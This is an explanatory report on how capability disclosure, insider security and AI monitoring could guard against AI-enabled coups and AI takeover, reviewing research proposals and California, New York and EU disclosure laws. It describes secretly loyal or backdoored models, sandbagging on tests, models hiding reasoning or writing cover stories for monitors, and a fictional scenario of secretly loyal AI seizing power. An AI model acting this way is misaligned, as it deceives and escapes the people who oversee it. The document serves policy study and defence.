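# Capability disclosure, insider security and AI monitoring as safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs

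## How a few people, or an AI system, could use advanced AI to seize power

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group who rely on AI systems instead of human supporters. An AI takeover is a seizure of power by AI systems acting on goals of their own. The term "power grab" covers both. Neither has happened, and both would require AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyze the danger of coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long report from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Several of the remedies they propose would also make an AI takeover harder. These include telling outsiders what AI systems can do, stopping people inside AI companies from tampering with training, and monitoring what the systems do and what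 people ask of them.

### Why coups have needed many people

Coups come in two main kinds. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy important buildings and announce that the government has fallen. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and, in most observers' view, an authoritarian country by 2020, though it is hard to say exactly when democracy ended.

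Davidson's account of military coups relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers in a crisis want above all to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A soldier who loathes the government may still obey it because he expects his comrades to obey it too and to arrest him if he rebels. Plotters therefore have to make soldiers expect each other to go along with the coup. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them, in terms modest enough to believe, and the announcement looks true when nobody is heard opposing it. Some plotters call the top commanders into one room and declare that everyone present has agreed, expecting that nobody will object.

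A handful of soldiers can be enough to carry out a coup. Forethought cites the sixty troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But such a small group still needs thousands of others to stand aside, and afterwards it needs the country to keep functioning. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. People seldom attempt coups in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

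Power grabs have required the cooperation of many people, and advanced AI could make those people unnecessary. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic argues that people's power to refuse has been a natural check on illegitimate rule, and that this check disappears if AI systems can do the work of those who refuse. The company wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to withhold its help even if Anthropic asks for it. If AI systems did not refuse, a ruler could withstand a general strike and later discard the supporters who had helped in the coup.

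Davidson and his co-authors roughly estimate that a company in 2030 could run millions or billions of AI copies to replace human workers, if AI systems needed no more computation than a human brain for the same work. Each copy would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American employee. The range is wide partly because the brain's computing power is uncertain, with the figures they use running from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Soldiers and manual workers are harder to replace than office staff because replacing them takes robots, and Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that robots able to match people at every task still require significant technical progress.

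### How developers make and use a frontier model

An AI workforce's loyalties would depend on how its developers made it. To build a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, developers first collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In post-training, developers shape the model's conduct with smaller sets of chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They alternate this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They can also teach the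 model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. A guardrail-free or "helpful-only" model complies with such requests because its developers did not train it to refuse. Next, developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, or the web browser, memory and other tools that turn it into an AI agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often comes months before public release and sometimes without one. Developers release a model by offering it to customers online or publishing its weights for anyone to download, and they continue to monitor and update it afterwards.

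At each of these stages, some people have more power over the model than any customer will. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, from a contractor to the chief executive, and some authors also count AI agents. Much discussion of security at AI companies concerns confidentiality, which means preventing anyone from stealing or reading a model's weights. Integrity, which means preventing unauthorised changes to a system, matters at least as much for guarding against power grabs. One way to violate integrity is data poisoning, adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend.

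### Three things that would make a coup easier

Forethought names three risk factors, the most overt of which is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning one that obeys a single leader or a small group. This can come about without anyone plotting it. In one example, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and no one has settled which comes first when the two conflict. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that carries out any legal instruction. That system would plant a hidden loyalty in the company's next model if told to, because doing so may break no law. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly obedient by default, and it expects strong pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. But it worries that leaders have both the motive and the authority to push for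 obedience instead, that correct behaviour in ambiguous cases is hard to specify, and that a crisis would rush these decisions.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The model behaves well in tests and in ordinary service until that person or group, its principal, has a use for it. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. The danger grows with scale, because many seemingly different systems may all descend from one compromised model. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that a coup would be harder to start if AI systems were as diverse in their loyalties as people are. Davidson replied that 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, which is similar to Singh's argument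 about hesitant battalions.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It can arise between companies, as rising costs or a government takeover of the field leave fewer of them at the frontier. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains why even a short lead might matter. The top companies have stayed within a few months of one another, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of the same few months would mean a far larger gap in ability. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation of that research. Cotra says her argument depends on how fast progress accelerates. If it stays gradual, competitors catch up and governments can compare the leader's systems with theirs.

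Access to the strongest systems can also narrow within a company. Executives may restrict it on security grounds, and the systems may replace the researchers who now need them for their work. The few people who still have access could hide what the systems can do. As Forethought noted, no rule in April 2025 required companies to publish the capabilities of models they deployed internally. A model with a secret loyalty could also deliberately score badly when outsiders tested it.

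A small group with such an advantage could develop weapons without workers who might blow the whistle, get better political advice than its opponents, or hack the military's own machines. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that the hacking route is closer to feasible since Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own. That is evidence about attackers' capabilities, but the route also requires armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, since otherwise there would be too few weapons to hijack.

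### From one risk factor to the next

Each of these conditions helps bring about the others. Openly obedient AI engineers can plant secret loyalties in the models they build. A head of state with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those already there would support a coup. A secretly loyal model gives its principal exclusive access to its full abilities, because it can give everyone else second-rate work and misleading advice.

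Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate the chain with an invented case. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, broad authority. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Reeves gives the order, the AI workforce builds the loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation passes it to the next. Outside testers find nothing because the project's methods are far ahead of theirs. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate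 a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

The plot in this story depends mainly on each model passing its loyalty to Reeves on to the next. Even careful vetting by a military buyer can come too late, because the tampering happened inside the developer several generations earlier, and the compromised systems may have worked hard to pass the tests. The developer that planted the fault may also be the only organisation with the expertise to find it. However, the plot also needs several other things to go right for Reeves. His project has no near rival, although competitors of similar ability could have built systems to monitor his. The loyalty survives every round of retraining, and the army automates so far that its commanders cannot countermand the machines. The plot also becomes possible only once Reeves's human researchers have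 gone, since someone on any of dozens of teams could have noticed and objected.

### The same steps without a plotter

Much the same could happen without Reeves if the AI systems that design their successors had an aim of their own that no human chose. Such systems would be misaligned, meaning that they tend to act against the intentions of their developers, their users or society. Misalignment can arise by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the intended one, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved.

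The authors of the coup scenario reduce each threat to three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers build superhuman AI | Developers build superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Experts disagree widely about the risk of an AI takeover. Some consider it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others take even human extinction seriously. The risk of a coup by people using AI does not depend on who is correct, since such a coup can succeed with AI that does exactly what its controllers want. A coup can also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought describes a plotter who relies on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup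 succeeds for a while, and then the systems take power for themselves.

A power grab by a few people and one by an AI system depend on the same conditions, and each of the three safeguards addresses one of them. The first condition is that outsiders know little about what a company's systems can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those deployed internally. An executive can therefore build up an advantage that nobody thinks to counter, and a misaligned system can grow powerful without outsiders noticing. A company can remedy this through disclosure, by publishing what its systems can do, reporting it to a government in confidence, or admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee.

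Training that has gone wrong unnoticed can also enable a power grab, whether by people or by an AI system. Insider security protects training from an executive who wants a loyal model. It can also protect training from AI agents, because a misaligned agent that does a company's research could pass its own goals to the next model, much as Reeves's workforce passed on his. But security helps less against AI takeover, because a model can also acquire a bad goal by accident. Nobody tampered with the coin-collecting agent, and perfect security would not have corrected it. Developers therefore also need alignment audits, which look for hidden objectives in a model, however they arose.

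Finally, both kinds of power grab require AI systems to do a lot of work that nobody examines. Reeves had to give his order to an AI workforce, and a misaligned system would have to take steps of its own. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews the activity of AI systems and raises alerts. It can review activity as it happens, or afterwards from a tamper-evident log, which is stored so that changes or deletions can be detected. Forethought recommends both, because a single exchange may look innocent. Someone who asks an AI to find a flaw in software may intend to fix it or exploit it, and their intent may become clear only over many sessions.

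The report also recommends that government contracts and developers' rules for model behaviour require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with secret loyalties. It says companies should share their strongest systems with several independent parties, and governments should divide control over military AI so that no one person commands enough of it for a coup. It advises against merging frontier development into a single project unless other dangers require it. Some of these measures work mainly against human plotters. Dividing command of a robot army among many officers, for instance, constrains a general far more than it constrains robots that have stopped taking orders. Disclosure, insider security and monitoring are the focus here because they apply to power grabs by both people and AI systems.

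## What AI companies would disclose about their systems, to whom, and what it would achieve

Disclosure can stop a power grab only if someone measures what a company's AI systems can do, people outside the group that controls those systems learn the result, and those people have the power and time to act on it. An army that learns that a model can break into its networks can fix the weaknesses before anyone attacks. A legislature can summon the chief executive or delay a contract, and employees who discover what a project is for can refuse to work on it.

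### Which abilities to report

Forethought wants companies to report how good their systems are at five things: AI research, military research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. AI research deserves the closest watch, because a company whose systems can do it may soon develop the other four capabilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that reports on how far a company has automated its research could warn governments early that capabilities are accelerating.

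| Capability | What a plotter could do with it | How testers can measure it | Who should be able to use it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Improve the company's systems and hide loyalties in them | Benchmarks of research and software engineering; share of the company's real engineering tasks the model can complete | Employees and auditors |
| Military research | Build weapons without workers who might object | Experiments on how much a model helps people develop biological or chemical weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
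| Hacking | Take over an army's machines | Hacking exercises | People who secure critical systems, before anyone else |
| Strategy | Plan the coup and find weak points in the constitution | No established test | Most people, or at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Persuasion | Produce propaganda | Experiments on how far a model shifts people's judgments | No separate recommendation |

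Some of these tests suit this purpose better than others. The weapons tests that Delaney and colleagues list cover biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which terrorists are more likely to use than coup plotters, and nothing on their list measures skill in political or military strategy. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose "coup evaluations" of whether a system could help with a coup and whether it would. They leave the design of these tests to future research.

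### Why released models are not enough

AI companies use their strongest models themselves before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During that time, as Delaney and colleagues point out, a model and the employees who use it can often reach training infrastructure, model weights and security controls that customers cannot. Some employees may use versions without guardrails. A model that is never sold does not get the outside testing that comes with a launch. Internal models are also the ones that could pass a secret loyalty on to the next generation of models.

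Researchers disagree about which models count as internal. Stix and colleagues include only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) reject that definition in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, because it excludes any model the company also sells. They would cover every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues also include public models that staff use with wider access or fewer safety filters. The broader definitions address the risk of a coup better. An executive who wanted a successor model loyal to them could get help from a model the company already sells, with its guardrails removed, and the company would not have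 to report this under the narrow definition.

### Who uses the systems, and for what

A powerful model is more dangerous when one person has sole use of it than when thousands of employees use it for ordinary work. Forethought therefore wants companies to disclose who uses their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. It also wants them to disclose their written rules for how models should behave, their safeguards against coups, and their own estimates of the risk.

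Charnock and colleagues turn much of this into questions that a company could answer. Roughly how many employees have access to the internal models, and how senior are they? What share of the computing power the company uses to run models goes to internal ones, averaged over a month? Do those models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? Has the company tested its monitors by trying to make a model fool them?

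In the invented case of Nathan Reeves, the answers would have changed long before robots surrounded the White House. The number of people with access would have dropped as he replaced his researchers with AI, and the share of training changes reviewed by humans would have approached zero. Computing power would have gone to an AI adviser with a single user. Only the last change is odd by itself, since a company that automated its research for honest reasons would also report the other two. But together they would have given outsiders a reason to look more closely while there was still time to act.

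### Three designs for regular reports

| | Stix and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Highly advanced systems that only the company can use | Internal systems riskier than anything the company has released | Any model that does privileged work |
| Content | Capabilities, rules on who may use the system, test results, safeguards | Means, motive and opportunity, for AI systems and for insiders | Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations, governance |
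| Timing | Before internal use begins | Within 14 days of a change that undermines the last report, and at least quarterly | After any significant change, and at least every 90 days |
| Who gets the details | Staff with access and selected government agencies | Regulators | Regulators and trusted third parties |
| What the public gets | An outline of how the company governs internal use | A redacted summary, mostly without the part on insiders | A high-level summary |

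Charnock and colleagues mostly ask for facts. Their capabilities category covers benchmark scores and how internal models differ from public ones. Usage covers the models' tasks and how independently they work, and safety mitigations covers monitoring and attempts to defeat it. Governance covers forbidden uses, rules for staff, responses to bad behaviour and the list of who has access. Since companies may balk at the full set, the paper picks out four items that offer a lot of benefit at little cost:

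- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it would do about them
- how the abilities of internal models diverge from those of public ones
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- how much of the training pipeline human experts review, and by what methods

This is a sensible start for guarding against an AI takeover, but it is incomplete as a safeguard against a coup because it leaves out who has access and how much computing power they use.

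Delaney and colleagues want companies to provide a safety case as well as facts. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company makes one for AI systems that might misbehave on their own and another for insiders. Each covers means (whether the model or insider could do the harm, and do it covertly), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether access controls and monitoring would let them). Arguments that they lack the means weaken as models improve, and arguments that they lack the opportunity are strongest when people keep testing the controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since capable models in wide use may have both means and opportunity. The risk does not have to be zero, but the company must show that internal use adds little to the risk from publicly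 available systems. It must also present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain why it left out any evidence.

This framework is better at exposing a rogue employee than a rogue chief executive. For insiders, the evidence about motive consists of background checks, records of security violations and counts of people the company has flagged, and a company seldom compiles such information about its own chief executive.

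Only Stix and colleagues design their proposal around the risk of a small group gathering power unseen, along with the risk of losing control of an AI system. They would have each company write a system card before its own staff start using a model. Companies now publish these documents, which describe a model's capabilities and safety work, when they release the model. An oversight board, possibly made up of outsiders or government officials, would decide what to share and with whom. In return, governments might offer companies help with security or access to energy. Early reporting is the main strength of the proposal, which depends on companies agreeing to take part and on the board resisting pressure from the people it oversees.

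### Full detail for some, summaries for everyone else

To prevent coups, Forethought would ideally have AI companies make all of this information public. It accepts that national security, trade secrets and the risk of misuse will often rule that out. In those cases it wants the information to go to a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified. Including opposition legislators matters because a report that goes only to government agencies may end up with a head of state who is planning an executive coup.

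Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards meant to catch violations, such as a particular monitoring set-up. Describing the methods rarely exposes a specific weakness, so the company can do that publicly and send details of the safeguards through the secure channels that auditors already use. It can report computing power as a rough index, and reveal which models descend from which after a short delay. Delaney and colleagues put the material on insiders in a separate confidential annex, because a description of access rules and vetting would show a malicious employee how to get around them. They add that whoever redacts the public version should consider that AI systems may read it, since a misbehaving model could learn from it too.

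### How far ahead internal models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company's internal models follow the same trend, a six-month lead would put them about 7 points (14 × 0.5) ahead of the best public model. If AI research sped up until progress was three times as fast, the same lead would put them about 21 points (42 × 0.5) ahead.

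| How long a company keeps a model to itself | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap if progress triples |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, as with Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Six months, as with GPT-4 | 7 | 21 |
| Ten months, as with OpenAI's o1 | 12 | 35 |

Seven points is a little less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It is also close to the average gap in 2026 between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights, which Epoch AI put at 8 points. Twenty-one points is the gap between o3-mini, released in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If AI delivered three years' progress in four months, as Davidson thinks possible, a four-month lead would amount to 42 points, more than the rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to Fable 5.

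The calculation has several weaknesses. A six-week lead is too small to distinguish from measurement error, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159 to 166. Progress also comes in jumps. Extending the trend from Fable 5's score of 162 in June gives about 168 in early November, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Points also don't translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

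The weakest assumption is that internal models follow the public trend, and only the companies can check it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or to stop training new ones. Some of the models' abilities were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said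 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

"Far more powerful" could mean five points on Epoch's index or fifty. Not long before, the gap had seemed modest. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that private information from inside an AI company was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They reasoned that competition was pushing companies to release models soon after finishing them. But they expected the advantage to grow if one company pulled ahead by automating its research, because it would then be under less pressure to release its models. The Axios report suggests that companies may also hold models back because they cannot make them safe enough to sell.

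The same arithmetic applies to how often companies should report. At the current pace, the best score rises by about 3.5 points in 90 days. If progress tripled, it would rise by 10, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a quarterly report could be a generation out of date. The 14-day deadline that Delaney and colleagues propose would reduce the rise to less than 2 points even at that faster pace. But it would depend on the company noticing and admitting that its last safety case no longer holds.

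### Could disclosure backfire?

Reports might push rivals to develop AI faster. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may feel compelled to follow if it sees a competitor move much of its computing power to internal research. Partly for this reason, Stix and colleagues would tell the public little. Both groups would send the sensitive details to regulators or other trusted recipients instead. How much this helps depends on what rivals already know. In the post by Buck and Anders, Buck writes that some AI companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. If so, secrecy may keep more information from legislators than from competitors.

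Reports could also help thieves by showing which model is worth stealing or where its protections are weak. Sharing details confidentially reduces this risk and can also strengthen the protections. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, which the companies used to improve their safeguards. But confidentiality conflicts with Forethought's wish for many recipients, because each additional person who receives the full report makes it harder for a plotter to suppress but also easier for a thief to get.

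A model may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A report based on its scores would then be wrong even if everyone at the company were honest. Stix and colleagues warn that a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could hide its knowledge of weapons in this way. By 2025 researchers had seen frontier models strategically introduce subtle mistakes into their answers. A secretly loyal model could also sandbag to help the person or group it serves.

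The report by Stix and colleagues recommends testing a model for scheming before anyone uses it internally. The testers should include outside experts with enough time, the ability to retrain the model, and access to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Anthropic did some of this in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before internal use, which included checks for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. But written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

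Evidence from outside testing may therefore be more reliable. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI systems and how much to those designed by humans. They also suggest comparing spending on running research models with spending on researchers' salaries. A model can deliberately fail a test, but it would be hard to hide that a company had handed most of its research over to the model. These figures would mainly show ability in AI research, and little about whether a model could hack an army or plan a coup.

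The company itself could also lie. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check a report without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record for regulators to use later. That record would be less of a deterrent to someone who expects to be running the government by then. Forethought relies instead on auditors with deep access, and on protection for whistleblowers if other measures fail. Pressure to publish its failings may also lead a company to avoid looking for them. Confidential reviews should make that less likely.

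### Giving rivals the models themselves

A more radical proposal, internal model transparency, would require companies to share the models themselves as well as information about them. Once a company began using a model internally, it would have to give researchers at rival companies access to it. The main aim is to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose that Anthropic had the best coding model and Google DeepMind had the best data on scientific research. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to overtake DeepMind in science. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the same coding model with its better data and build the better model for science. Anthropic's spending on the coding model would have given its rival the same advantage. In theory, each company would then spend less on automating research and more on things it could keep to itself. The proposal also wouldn't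 require a regulator to judge which models are dangerous.

The theory works only to the extent that companies build coding models to get ahead in research. They also earn a lot from selling these models, and would keep improving them for customers. In the short run the rule would probably speed up progress overall, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. A company could evade the rule by serving rivals a weakened version or charging a prohibitively high price. It would have reason to try, since companies already guard this advantage. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may hold back models that would speed up a competitor's research, citing Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude.

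The proposal would help more directly against a coup, because nobody would have exclusive access to the best model. Rivals could find out what it can do, test it for hidden objectives and use it to defend themselves. But sharing the model would also give them abilities that Forethought wants few people to have, such as weapons research. And if the model had a secret loyalty, that loyalty could spread to every company that used the shared model to build its next one. A government that bought from all of these companies, so that no single developer could betray it, would then have the same secret loyalty in every system.

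## Disclosure rules and outside inspection as of late 2026

In December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act required large AI companies to disclose what they knew about the dangers of their models. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Six companies had also signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside inspectors. The American laws deal with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control, so a company's leaders could prepare a coup without triggering most of the laws' requirements.

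### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

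Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers tampering as well as theft, by insiders as well as outsiders, so it is directly relevant to secret loyalties. But the Act sets no minimum standard of protection, and the company could argue that a change to the weights was authorised if the chief executive approved it.

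When a company releases a new frontier model to any third party, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no public report, however capable it is.

Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" it proposes, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The information may therefore reach only a few emergency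 officials, whereas Forethought wanted it to reach legislators from every major party.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Violations include failing to file a required report or follow the company's own framework, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

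### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The revision brought the act close to California's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

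New York's deadlines are shorter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement on the original signing. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

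Reports go to a new office, funded by developers' fees, in the state's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can also make rules. It could perhaps use them to ask for details relevant to a coup, such as how many employees can use an internal model, but it could not rewrite the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

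Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement must identify the company and, if it is privately or closely held, give information about its ownership. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes this mainly as a compliance task. The filing has some value for guarding against coups because officials learn who could give the company orders, but they don't learn who has access to the strongest model.

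### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay.

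A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Signatories send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

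Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with California's, where companies publish their reports, so employees, journalists and opposition politicians can read them too.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
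| Main reports | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Public safety framework and release reports; statement of ownership | Framework and model reports |
| Official recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
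| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a penalty of $1 million for a violation in California, $3 million for a repeated violation in New York, and $600 million in Europe. Even the largest penalty would not deter someone plotting a power grab, but it might persuade a board to look into what its chief executive was doing.

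### Does a coup count as a serious risk?

Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
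- evaded the control of its developer or user

The RAISE Act uses the same definition.

SB 53 would mostly not cover Nathan Reeves, the fictional project head who takes over the United States with secretly loyal robots. If his robots surrounded the White House and nobody fought back, there would be no deaths and little damage. Even if more than 50 people died, the second condition would not apply, because the robots would have been acting on a human's orders. The third might apply, because the army is a user of those robots and they would have stopped obeying it. But SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Reeves ran a federal project, and he could have claimed that everything before the last day was lawful.

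The definition of a critical safety incident is no better at covering preparations for a power grab. A company has to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if the change leads to death or bodily injury, so a hidden loyalty that has not yet hurt anyone is not reportable on that ground. Even without injury, an incident can count if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke it, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model that concealed its abilities from the company's safety team might qualify, but if the chief executive had ordered the deception, it would be hard to say that the model was deceiving its developer.

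These definitions fit AI takeover much better than coups. The legislators had in mind cases such as a misaligned system evading its developer's control, and the duty to assess internal use applies to such a system before any release. The laws are still of some use against coups. A model that can break into an army's networks should do well in hacking tests, so the company's risk assessments may reveal the ability even though nobody has asked who intends to use it. But a model's skill at political strategy and persuasion could improve a great deal without appearing in any report that California requires.

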